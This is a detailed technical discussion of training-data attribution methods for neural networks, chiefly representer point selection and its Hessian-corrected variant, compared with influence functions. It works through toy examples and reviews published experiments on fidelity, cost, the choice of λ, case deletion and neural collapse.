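### How closely the sum reproduces the output

Yeh and colleagues tested the teacher method on VGG-16, an image-recognition network, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. They refitted the last layer with λ = 0.001, computed the weighted sum for every training and test image, and applied the softmax. The Pearson correlation between these probabilities and the network's actual output was almost 1 on both sets. The whole procedure took less than a minute, starting from the trained network.

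It isn't entirely clear which network's output they used. In the paper's notation, "actual output" refers to the refitted network, not the original one. If the term has that meaning here, the two quantities differ only through the convergence error, and the check shows that the optimiser converged but not how well the student matches the teacher.

A high Pearson correlation is also easier to get than it seems. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticise Yeh and colleagues for using it, because covariance can be mistaken for faithfulness. Most points in the plot for VGG-16 lie near 0 or 1, and such clusters can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose two models both give a class a probability of around 0.95 on the same tenth of the images and around 0.05 on the rest, and within each group their probabilities vary independently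 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The correlation is still 0.99, though the models agree only on which group each image belongs to.

Engel and colleagues instead use Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example it would be only 0.18. They also measure how often two models assign the same wrong class to the same input. That seems especially useful here, because people often use representer points to explain an error.

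Comparing probabilities after the softmax can also miss large differences in the logits, which are what the method decomposes. With two classes, logits of 5 and −5 give the first class a probability of 0.99995, and logits of 10 and −10 give it a probability of almost 1. A student could therefore closely match the teacher's probabilities on confident predictions even if its logits, and the representer values that add up to them, were only half as large.

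### Cost compared with influence functions

Once the last layer is at a stationary point and the weights and training feature vectors are computed, explaining the prediction for a new test image requires only one pass through the network and one inner product per training example. With an influence function, each test image usually requires a new estimate of the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 random test images from each of two datasets, and Yolcu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a ResNet-18.

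| Timed by | Dataset | Refitting, once | Representer values, per test image | Influence functions, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 7.09 s | 0.10 s | 267 s |
| Yeh and colleagues | Animals with Attributes | 12.41 s | 0.19 s | 173 s |
| Yolcu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 65.49 s | 0.0032 s | 785 s |

Compared with influence functions, representer points save more time on the first test image than the refit takes. At the speeds Yeh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, explaining 1,000 images would take under two minutes with representer points and about three days with influence functions. The time for influence functions varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds per image.

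Influence functions don't have to be this slow. Yolcu and colleagues restricted them to the last layer, which has only 5,120 weights in a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries. A computer can calculate and invert this matrix once, adding a small constant to the diagonal if necessary, and reuse the inverse for every test image. Much of the 785 seconds therefore comes from repeating an iterative approximation for each image. This shortcut stops working for larger layers. With 50 classes and 2,048 features, as for ResNet-50 on the animal photographs, the Hessian would have over ten billion entries.

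Influence estimates have also become much faster since 2018. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) reports a method up to 4,100,000 times faster than the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient approximation of them. If both figures came from the same setting, that approximation would be about 370 times faster than the original, which would cut 267 seconds to less than one. The figures may well come from different settings, so this is only a rough guide. Because many entries of a training example's gradient are close to zero, another recent method, *GraSS*, can compress the gradients so that time and memory grow more slowly than gradient size.

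The amount of computation remains a problem for large generative models. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) still calls existing methods impractical for real applications because each query takes so much of it. The paper trains a feature space in which a quick search finds the images that a slow method would have picked. Representer point selection is fast for a similar reason, since it stores vectors that can be compared quickly.

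So the gap of 2018 has narrowed, but an inner product with stored features is still hard to beat.

### The choice of λ

According to Yeh and colleagues, a small λ lets the student come arbitrarily close to the teacher but may slow convergence. Sui and colleagues found that λ also changes which training examples rank highest. They refitted the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet with four values of λ and listed the top three training images for the same test image each time.

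| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

The numbers identify training images. None of them appears in all four lists, and the list for the smallest λ shares no images with the others. This is only one test image, and a top three out of thousands can change even if most representer values barely change. A rank correlation over the whole training set would better measure how much the explanation changes. Still, people who use the method mostly look at the top few images, so the choice of λ matters to them.

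Incomplete convergence may be part of the reason, because the same leftover gradient causes an error 10,000 times larger at λ = 0.00001 than at λ = 0.1. But the ranking can depend on λ even if every refit converges perfectly, as a very small model shows.

Suppose a network has one feature and decides between two classes with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns its single logit z into the probability of the first class. The teacher's weight is 2, and there are two training examples, with features 1 and 3. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.881 and 0.998. Fitting a student with a small and a large λ gives the following results:

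| λ | Student's weight | Share of the first example | Share of the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.94 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 26% | 74% |

Both decompositions are exact, but they put the two examples in opposite orders, and they do so for every test input.

This happens because λ determines which examples have the largest gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities. With a large λ, the student's weights are close to zero and its probabilities are nearly the same for every input. This gap is then about equally large on all examples that the teacher confidently assigns to the same class, so feature similarity largely decides the ranking. With a small λ, the student nearly matches the teacher. The slight remaining shrinkage of W changes the probabilities most where the teacher's prediction is uncertain, so uncertain examples such as the first one get the larger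 weights.

As λ falls, the weights approach a limit, provided the refit always converges. In the small model, the first example's share approaches 83 per cent. This limit seems the best candidate for an explanation of the teacher itself, because it no longer depends on λ. It can be hard to reach, though, as λ has to be small compared with the curvature of the loss, which is close to zero if the teacher is very confident on nearly all training examples. The lists for λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.00001 share no image, so at least one of the two refits was probably still far from the limit or had not converged.

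### Which network the explanation describes

Sui and colleagues object that it is hard to say whether the resulting explanation describes the original network or the fine-tuned one. In the slides for their paper, they answer that it is faithful to the fine-tuned network and not to the original. This is one of their reasons for developing a Hessian-corrected method that needs no refitting.

The objection that this explains a different model is strictly correct, since the sum is exact only for the student. How much this matters depends on how far the two networks differ. They share all their features and have linear last layers, so if they gave the same probabilities for every possible feature vector, their last layers could differ only by the shift that the softmax ignores. The objection is pedantic at λ = 0.001, where the student in the small model has a weight of 1.94, compared with the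 teacher's 2, and the shares are within two percentage points of their limit. It is decisive at λ = 1, where the student's weight is 0.29.

Even when the student matches the teacher perfectly, the terms may not show how training built the teacher's last layer. They show one way to rebuild it from the training examples. The student's weights depend only on the features and the teacher's outputs, so two teachers that agree on these get the same explanation, even if they learned from different labels or saw the data in a different order.

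Using the refitted network for the predictions as well removes the ambiguity, provided it is accurate enough. Otherwise, one should at least run it on the input being explained and compare its probabilities with the original network's. Yeh and colleagues do not report this comparison for the twelve antelopes that their original network mistook for deer. If the refitted network classified some of them correctly, the four training images would be explaining the low antelope score of a network that did not make the error.

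## What a representer value says about removing a training example

Even after a perfect refit, a representer value is only a training example's share of a logit. The example with the largest share is not necessarily the one whose removal would change the prediction most, which matters because people usually look for influential examples to decide which ones to correct or delete. The model with three training points is small enough to check this directly.

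### Retraining without each example

The removal effect of a training example is the original score of the test point (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.188, minus its score after solving the stationarity condition with only the other two examples. The constant 2λn stays at 1 throughout. If λ stayed fixed instead, going from three examples to two would weaken the penalty relative to each remaining loss, and the result would combine the effect of the removal with the effect of the weaker penalty.

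| Training features | Representer value | Score without the example | Removal effect | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.576 | −0.100 | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| (0, 1) | −0.544 | 0.557 | −0.369 | −0.207 |
| Sum | 0.188 | | −0.007 | 0.030 |

The second example has the largest representer value, but removing the third changes the score more. The influence function underestimates all three effects but ranks them correctly. As with the average of 2, 5 and 8, the removal effects don't add up to the prediction. They sum to −0.007 and the prediction is 0.188, so no way of dividing up the prediction could have matched them.

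The signs agree at this test point, but they can differ at others. At (0.1, 1), the first example contributes 0.026 to a score of −0.246, yet removing it and retraining raises the score to −0.229. Both the first and second examples have a target of 1, and without the first, the model fits the second partly by raising w₂ from −0.32 to −0.29. This outweighs the fall in w₁ because the score at this point depends mostly on w₂.

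### What the inverse Hessian adds

In this example, the influence function differs from the representer value only in how it measures similarity. Because 2λn = 1, each weight αᵢ equals the residual, and the two formulas are

representer value: αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x)

influence on the score: αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(x)

Here H is the Hessian of the summed losses plus the penalty, with rows (2.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 2.36). Its curvature is 3 along (0.8, 0.6) and 2 along the perpendicular direction. The second example lies along the higher-curvature direction, so H⁻¹ divides its similarity to the test point by three, from 0.96 to 0.32. The third example lies partly along the lower-curvature direction, so its similarity shrinks proportionally less, from 0.80 to 0.304. Multiplying these values by the residuals, 0.60 and −0.68, puts the third example first.

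When the second example is removed, the other two still have much of the same effect on the fitted model, and H⁻¹ accounts for this. A representer value does not, because it depends on the other examples only through the fitted model, which determines the residual.

The influence function still falls short because it extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight to its complete removal. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, discuss a formula that corrects for this by dividing by one minus a quantity usually called the leverage. For the squared loss, the leverage is

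hᵢ = f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(xᵢ)

and it measures how far the model's output on a training example follows that example's own target. The three leverages are 0.39, 0.33 and 0.44. Dividing the influence values by 0.61, 0.67 and 0.56 gives exactly the removal effects in the table, because the formula is exact for a linear model with the squared loss and this penalty.

Leverage matters most for examples that a model has memorised. Suppose an unusual training example has a residual of 0.01 and a leverage of 0.99. The model fits it almost perfectly, but only because the example is in the training set. Without it, the error on that input would be 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The example's representer value is proportional to its residual, so it would probably rank low, even for a test input identical to it.

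Tong and colleagues study TRAK, a widely used attribution method that replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the gradients by random projection and then applies the leave-one-out formula. They prove that TRAK can get the exact ranking badly wrong and still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones, at least for models with fewer parameters than training examples. If that separation is enough, swapping the second and third examples is a minor error. But their proof doesn't cover representer values, and the memorised example shows that these can miss a strong influence altogether.

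Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar distinction in their survey's table comparing the main methods. They mark influence functions, but not representer points, as an estimate of the effect of leaving one example out.

### Other similarities with the same sum

Representer values add up to the logit exactly, but that doesn't show they are the right shares, because other weights or other similarities can produce the same sum. Tsai and colleagues showed this for weights. Yeh and colleagues don't discuss it for similarities, but it follows from their theorem in one line.

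Let w be the weight vector of one output, so that w = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ). Take any symmetric, positive semi-definite matrix M that leaves w unchanged, so that Mw = w, and use f(xᵢ)ᵀM f(x) as the similarity. Then

Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀM f(x) = wᵀM f(x) = (Mw)ᵀf(x) = wᵀf(x)

The terms add up to the same logit for every input, the weights αᵢ are the original ones, and the new similarity is still a kernel. The standard method uses the identity matrix for M. A simple alternative is M = wwᵀ/‖w‖², which makes the similarity of two inputs the product of their scores, divided by ‖w‖². One can also mix the two:

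M = c I + (1 − c) wwᵀ/‖w‖²

for any c ≥ 0. The three-point model then has the following decompositions at (0.6, 0.8):

| c | First example | Second example | Third example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 1 (standard) | 0.156 | 0.576 | −0.544 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 1.083 | −1.151 | 0.188 |

With c = 0, the third example changes from strongly inhibitory to mildly excitatory. Its residual and the model's output on it are both negative, so under this similarity measure it counts as having helped build the weight vector that gives the test point a positive score.

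With c = 0, the three examples get about 30, 37 and 33 per cent of the score for every test input, and an explanation that never changes with the input is of little use. With c = 2, the shares vary with the input, and the third example overtakes the second. The sum gives no reason to prefer c = 1 to c = 2.

The best argument for the ordinary inner product is that it matches the penalty. In the classical representer theorem, the kernel determines which norm the method penalises, and the penalty ‖W‖² corresponds to the kernel f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x). This is a good argument if the penalty was part of the original training. If it was added only in the refit, to make the decomposition possible, the argument applies only to the refitted model.

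A classifier with several classes leaves less freedom in choosing M if one M has to work for all of them, but usually still a great deal. In a network with ten classes and 512 features, the rows of W sum to zero at the stationary point, so they span at most nine dimensions. M has to leave those dimensions unchanged, but can do anything in the other 503 or more as long as it stays positive semi-definite. Similarity in those other directions can't affect any logit, because its contributions cancel across the training set, but it can affect individual terms in the sum. Two photographs may therefore get a large representer value partly because they share something that the last layer ignores.

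The inverse Hessian can also serve as M in this scheme, but it doesn't leave w unchanged, so the influence values in the first table add up to 0.030 and not to the score. A user has to choose between terms that add up to the score and terms that approximate the effect of removing a training example.

### Why influence functions returned zeros

One comparison by Yeh and colleagues seems to favour representer points over influence functions. For over 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, the influence function was exactly zero for every training image, so it couldn't rank them. For roughly another 200 test images, the largest influence was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. The representer values were not vanishingly small for any of the images.

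The two methods were explaining different quantities. The influence function estimated the change in the test loss, while a representer value is a share of a logit. To first order, the two are related by

change in test loss ≈ Σⱼ (pⱼ − tⱼ) · (change in logit j)

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, every factor pⱼ − tⱼ is close to zero, so the loss barely changes even if the logits move. If the correct class has a logit 60 above the next one, the factors are around 10⁻²⁶ or smaller. The influence also contains the training example's residual, and if that is equally small, the product is around 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. This may well be how the exact zeros arose, since Yeh and colleagues point to regions where the loss is flat.

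The same thing happened with a toy dataset of two well-separated groups of points in the plane. The influence function was zero for every training point, while representer values picked out points of both classes near the decision boundary. Yeh and colleagues expected those points to be the influential ones. But if the classes are so far apart that no single point matters to the loss, zero is a good estimate of the effect of removing one.

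The zeros are therefore a reason to explain logits when the network is confident, but they give little reason to prefer representer points. An influence function can use the gradient of the logit instead of the gradient of the test loss, as the influence values for the three-point model do, which removes the factors pⱼ − tⱼ. Tiny training residuals could still make the influence very small, whereas the penalised refit keeps at least some residuals away from zero.

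Representer points explain a prediction score, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) says it is unclear how they could explain the loss on a test example. The paper introduces TracIn, a method that adds up the effects of training steps, and notes that both TracIn and influence functions can explain either a loss or a prediction score. The difficulty for representer points is that the loss is not a linear function of the logits, so dividing the logits into contributions from training examples doesn't divide the loss in the same way.

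### Finding mislabelled images

Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of changing the training data in only one experiment, which involved correcting wrong labels. They flipped 40 per cent of the training labels and trained a logistic regression to tell automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was only 0.55. A simulated user then checked the training images in order and corrected any wrong labels. After each batch of corrections, they retrained the model and measured its accuracy. They compared several ways of ordering the images, including at random, by influence function and by |αᵢⱼ|, where j is the image's given label. All methods used a weight decay of 0.01, and the results are averages over five random splits.

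Checking labels in order of |α| uncovered about as many wrong ones as checking in order of influence and led to higher test accuracy. Both did better than random checking. Perhaps checking by |α| found the more damaging labels first, since each example contributes to W in proportion to its residual.

But this experiment doesn't test the part of the method that explains predictions. Since |α| is the residual divided by a constant, ranking by |α| is the same as ranking by residual, and the user starts with the images whose labels the model assigns the lowest probability. Ranking by training loss gives the same order, since −log p rises whenever p falls. The ranking uses no test images, and it depends on the similarity between images only through the fitted model.

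Checking large residuals first is a sensible and old way to find bad data. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe outlier tests from the 1960s and 1970s that pick the training example with the largest absolute residual. These tests assume that an outlier comes from a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. Cook and Weisberg later proved that under other assumptions, such as a shift in the variance, the most likely outlier may be a different example. So the success with flipped labels is good evidence that residuals are useful for cleaning data, but it provides little evidence about whether the training images listed for a particular prediction are responsible for it.

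### The case deletion test

The case deletion test is a more direct check. For a given test input, it ranks the training examples with the method in question, deletes the highest-ranked ones, retrains the network, and measures how far the prediction moves. It averages this change over many test inputs and compares it with the average change from deleting the same number of examples at random. If the method finds the examples that a prediction depends on, deleting them should move the prediction further than random deletion does.

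The idea of removing single examples comes from statistics, where Cook and Weisberg called it "case deletion diagnostics". With neural networks, deleting one example at a time rarely works, because the randomness of training hides the effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating a single effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. Deleting a group has a larger effect, but it measures something somewhat different, because the effect of removing related examples together is often greater than the sum of their individual effects.

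The outcome also depends on whether one ranks examples by absolute value or by most positive value. In the three-point model, the third example has the largest absolute influence, and deleting it moves the score by 0.369. The second has the largest absolute representer value, and deleting it moves the score by 0.288, so ranking by absolute value favours the influence function. Ranking by most positive value puts the second example first under both methods, which gives them the same result.

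Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran such a test on BERT, a language model that they trained further on two tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 50 random test inputs per task, they deleted the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples and retrained. They then measured the change in the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. All the gradient-based methods used only the last layer. The average falls in probability for six of the nine rankings, counting the random one, were:

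| Ranking | SST-2, 50 deleted | SST-2, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Distance between feature vectors | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |

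When Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted 50 training examples from SST-2, representer points did best. On MNLI, they did worst at both 50 and 500 deletions, and deleting their top 50 examples moved the predictions less than deleting 50 at random. The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so small differences at 50 deletions mean little. At 500 deletions, every method, including representer points, did far better than random deletion.

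So a representer ranking does help predict the effect of removing examples, but hardly better than much simpler rankings. Ranking by distance between feature vectors, which ignores residuals and labels, did about as well or better in three of the four columns. However, deleting 500 examples removes 7 per cent of the SST-2 training set and 5 per cent of the MNLI sample. If a method mostly picks examples with the predicted label, deleting them also makes that class rarer, which could lower its probability for many inputs. Randomly deleting examples with the same label would be a fairer baseline. The paper also doesn't report whether the last layer had reached a stationary point.

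The inverse Hessian may matter less in a real last layer than in the three-point model, where it decides which example comes first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence functions ranked the training examples in much the same order as the plain inner product of the gradients, which leaves the Hessian out, and the two did about equally well in the deletion test. However, their estimate of the inverse Hessian may have been too rough to make a difference. They used an iterative approximation with a large scaling factor to help it converge, and if such an iteration stops early, its result stays close to the original gradient.

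### Large residuals at the top of every list

In another experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each training sentence as the test input and checked whether each method ranked that same sentence first. On SST-2, the distance between feature vectors always ranked it first. Representer points ranked it first in 0.01 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 0.27 per cent. A random ranking of the 6,920 training sentences would put it first in about 0.01 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 0.14 per cent. Influence functions did no better. The cosine of the gradients ranked it first in 96 per cent.

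Pezeshkpour and colleagues' explanation is that a few training examples have such large gradients that they rank highest for any test input. For representer points, this happens because confidently classified examples have small weights, so a badly fitted training sentence that is moderately similar to the test sentence easily outranks an exact copy of it.

This isn't necessarily an error. If many others resemble a sentence, deleting it would change little, even the model's prediction for that sentence. But if the model has memorised the sentence, deleting it would matter a great deal. The representer value would be small in both cases, and the experiment can't distinguish them because it involves no retraining.

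Large residuals also make it harder to find the patterns a model has learned. Some language models predict that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected test pairs on which BERT had made this mistake and looked at the training pairs each method ranked highest. If a method had found the source of the mistake, those training pairs should also share many words. The top pair by representer value had an average overlap of 0.43, and the top ten 0.35, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Ranking by the distance between feature vectors or the cosine of the gradients gave overlaps between 0.55 and 0.57.

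Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, examined the same problem on images, text and tables. They didn't test representer points themselves, but they did test the inner product of the loss gradients, which they describe as similar. For the last layer alone, the relation is exact. The inner product of the gradients is

Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)(tⱼ − pⱼ) f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x)

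where tⱼ and pⱼ belong to the test input. This is a sum of the training example's representer values over all classes, each multiplied by the test input's residual for that class and by the constant 2λn. Hanawa and colleagues used all the layers of their networks, however, so their results carry over only in part.

Hanawa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether an explanation would seem reasonable to a user. In the identical class test, the highest-ranked training example should have the class that the model predicts for the test input. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained the model to predict only the group. The highest-ranked example should then come from the same original class as the test input. Yolcu later used both tests for DualXDA and gives the expected score of a random ranking as 1/C, where C is the number of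 classes. This is between 0.10 and 0.25 for the datasets Hanawa and colleagues used.

| Similarity | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of feature vectors | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cosine of feature vectors | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Influence function | 0.37 | 0.31 |

These are averages over all datasets and models. The inner products do much worse than the cosines, which Hanawa and colleagues traced to the length of the vectors. An inner product is the cosine times both lengths, so a training example with an extremely long vector can rank first even if its cosine is only slightly above zero. Such examples were rare in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but the influence function and the inner product of the gradients both selected them repeatedly for test images of different classes.

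Representer points should do better than this on the identical class test, but the reason is uninteresting. If the targets are labels and the features are never negative, the top excitatory example always has the predicted label, as with the grizzly bears, so representer points pass the test. The subclass test is harder because the ranking within a class depends on the residuals and the similarities, and one badly fitted example can dominate it.

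Using the cosine would remove this problem, but the terms would no longer add up to the logit, because the exact sum depends on the lengths of the feature vectors and the size of the residuals. A method that gives up the exact sum tends to produce a better list of similar examples, but it doesn't give the user a complete account of the score.

Both tests, though, check whether a user would find an explanation plausible, not what removing a training example would do, and the true cause of a prediction may look implausible. If a picture of an antelope labeled "zebra" taught a network to call antelopes zebras, a method that ranked that picture first would be right. It would pass the identical class test only because that test checks the label, and a user who saw the picture might still find the explanation odd.

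## Correcting the scores with the Hessian

Representer point selection also tends to list the same training images for test images that share a predicted class. Sui and colleagues identified this fault and developed a corrected score that uses the inverse Hessian. They call the original method RPS-L2, after its L2 penalty, and their own RPS-LJE, for "local Jacobian expansion". A Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives, here the gradient of the loss.

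### One list for a whole class

The four CIFAR-10 test images that got the same top three training images were all cars, classified by a ResNet-20 trained to tell cars from horses. The four cars still shared a top training image at each of five values of the penalty λ between 0.001 and 10, although that image changed with λ. For a network that Sui and colleagues trained on IMDB film reviews, four favourable reviews of different films likewise got the same three training reviews, and two unfavourable reviews shared another three.

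Such a list may describe what the network has learned about cars in general, but it doesn't help explain why the network misclassified a particular car.

The fault follows from the formula. Write the feature vector of a test image as f(x) = μ + d(x), where μ is the average feature vector of its predicted class and d(x) is the image's deviation from that average. The representer value of training example i for class j is then

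αᵢⱼ f(xᵢ)ᵀμ + αᵢⱼ f(xᵢ)ᵀd(x)

The first part is the same for every test image in the class, so it largely determines the order if the deviations are small. Suppose the similarities between the training and test images of a class all lie between 0.90 and 0.98. A training image whose weight is more than 9 per cent larger than another's then ranks above it for every test image. Weights can easily differ by much more than that because they are proportional to the residuals, which may be 0.1 for one image and 0.001 for another.

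Sui and colleagues attribute the identical lists to the product αᵢf(xᵢ), which is proportional to the gradient of the loss on a single training example. But large gradients produce identical lists only if the test images also have similar features. At (1, 0) in the three-point model, the example with the largest weight contributed nothing.

### Neural collapse

Networks tend to make the features within a class more similar as training goes on. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image-recognition network on seven datasets and kept training them long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. In this phase, the feature vectors of each class moved towards their class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles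 to one another, and the rows of the last layer lined up with them. They named this process neural collapse.

They regard it as beneficial because the networks also became more accurate on new images and more robust. According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), later theory has shown that the collapsed arrangement is optimal for standard training objectives. For representer points, however, the collapse removes the differences that could distinguish one test image of a class from another.

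If the collapse were complete, all training images of a class would have the same features and logits. With labels as targets, they would also have the same residuals and representer values, so there would be no way to rank them. When the collapse is nearly complete, small differences between training images can strongly affect their order. With two classes, a training image whose correct logit is 6 above the other has a residual of 0.0025, and one with a gap of 7 has a residual of 0.0009. The first image therefore gets almost three times the weight.

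*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features of real networks usually vary less within a class than those of earlier layers, but don't collapse completely. Also, Papyan and colleagues measured the features of training images, whereas the fault concerns test images, whose features may vary more.

Collapse is probably not the whole explanation either. The film review network's lists were identical even though it still made errors on its training data, and so had not reached the late phase that Papyan and colleagues studied. It may be enough that the last layer needs only one direction to separate two classes, and that training need not preserve much else.

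### Deriving the corrected score

Sui and colleagues aimed to decompose the trained network's logit without adding a penalty or refitting the last layer. The derivation is easiest to follow for a network with a single logit, wᵀf(x), where w is the vector of trained weights. Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient of the loss on training example i with respect to these weights.

The derivation assumes that training has nearly reached a stationary point, so that

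(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(w) ≈ 0

Next, take one small step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights from w to v and slightly increases the loss. In their slides, Sui and colleagues call v an "anchor point". The gradient at w can now be expanded to first order around v:

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(w) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(v) + H (w − v)

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at v. Since the left side is close to zero, solving for the trained weights gives

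w ≈ v − (1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹gᵢ(v)

This is a Newton step, a step of gradient descent in which the inverse Hessian sets the step size for each direction. It leads from v back to w, and each training example supplies one part of it. By the chain rule, gᵢ(v) = −rᵢ f(xᵢ), where rᵢ is the example's residual at v. Multiplying by the test features then gives

wᵀf(x) ≈ Σᵢ [ vᵀf(x)/n + rᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(x)/n ]

With several classes, we flatten W into a single vector, and H contains the second derivatives for every pair of its entries. The other steps are the same.

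### Damping

The formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, but the Hessian of an unpenalised softmax layer has no inverse. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all logits of an input equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in these directions. Sui and colleagues assume that the loss is strictly convex. Where it isn't, they follow Koh and Liang and replace H with H + δI, where δ is a small positive constant called damping.

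The value of δ doesn't affect the scores in these flat directions, because an example's residuals sum to zero across the classes and so its gradient has no component along them. But δ does matter in directions where the curvature is small but not zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that damping is hard to tune because there may be nothing to check the result against, and that the usual iterative estimate can diverge if the damping is too small. If δ is very large, H + δI is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the ranking becomes the one given by the residual times the plain inner product, as in RPS-L2.

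Weight decay already damps the Hessian somewhat, since the penalty adds 2λ to its diagonal. The derivation has to include the penalty in the loss, because without it the gradient at the trained weights is −2λw instead of zero.

### What the terms add up to

RPS-LJE gives every training example the same share of the nearby model's logit, vᵀf(x)/n. Only the other part of the score, the ranking term rᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(x)/n, distinguishes one example from another. The ranking terms add up to about (w − v)ᵀf(x), the negative of the change the ascent step made to the logit. If v equals w, they sum to zero, and the equal shares make up the entire logit.

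The model with three training points shows both parts. Its trained weights are (0.74, −0.32). Take (0.75, −0.30) as the nearby weights, include the penalty, and divide its gradient equally among the three examples. The test point with features (0.6, 0.8) then has the following decomposition:

| Training features | RPS-L2 value | Equal share | Ranking term | RPS-LJE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.156 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
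| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.576 | 0.070 | 0.173 | 0.243 |
| (0, 1) | −0.544 | 0.070 | −0.225 | −0.155 |
| Sum | 0.188 | 0.210 | −0.022 | 0.188 |

The sum is exact here because the loss is quadratic. The equal shares already add up to 0.210, and the ranking terms only correct the error that the ascent step introduced. Sui and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 or more between the RPS-LJE sums and the network's outputs, but this is weak evidence about the ranking. Since v is close to w, the equal shares alone would correlate almost as well.

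Adding the equal share preserves the order from the most positive to the most negative example, but it can change the order by absolute value. The third example has the largest ranking term by absolute value, and removing that example changes the score most, yet the second has the largest RPS-LJE value. The share can even change a sign, so an example with a ranking term of −0.05 would get a total of +0.02 and look excitatory. It therefore seems better to leave the equal share out when listing examples.

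In the corrected score, the inverse Hessian is between the two feature vectors, and in general no single weight per training example can turn f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) into f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹f(x) for every test input. Sui and colleagues still write their result in the same form as the original method, as a weight αᵢ times the inner product f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x), and Hammoudeh and Lowd describe it the same way, but this factoring is only formal.

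The first part of the sum has a similar problem. To factor f(xᵢ) out of the equal share, they divide by f(xᵢ) entry by entry. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2), the nearby model has weights (1, 1), and the test point has features (1, 0). The nearby model's logit is 1, but the factored formula gives 1.5. The division is also undefined for features that are exactly zero, which are common after a ReLU. DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, the documentation of an independent implementation, lists a small constant "to prevent division by zero", so that implementation may well keep the division. Computing the two parts directly avoids the problem.

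### An influence function for the logit

Apart from the ascent step, the ranking term in an RPS-LJE score is the influence function's estimate, restricted to the last layer, of how removing a training example would change the logit. An RPS-L2 score is instead the example's share of the logit.

Sui and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and list two differences. Koh and Liang's influence function is multiplied by the derivative of the loss on the test input, while RPS-LJE adds the nearby model's logit. RPS-LJE also takes its derivatives at v instead of w.

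With only two classes, multiplying by the derivative of the test loss can at most reverse the order of the training examples, because the derivative is the same number for all of them. The added logit is also the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect the order. When v is near w, the two methods should therefore agree closely, apart from a possible reversal.

For the car and horse images, RPS-LJE selects mostly the same training images as influence functions. Sui and colleagues show the four strongest positive and four strongest negative training images for each of three test images. Of the 24 entries in the RPS-LJE lists, 22 also appear in the corresponding influence function lists. The RPS-L2 lists are quite different, and two of the three test images have the same four negative images in the same order under RPS-L2.

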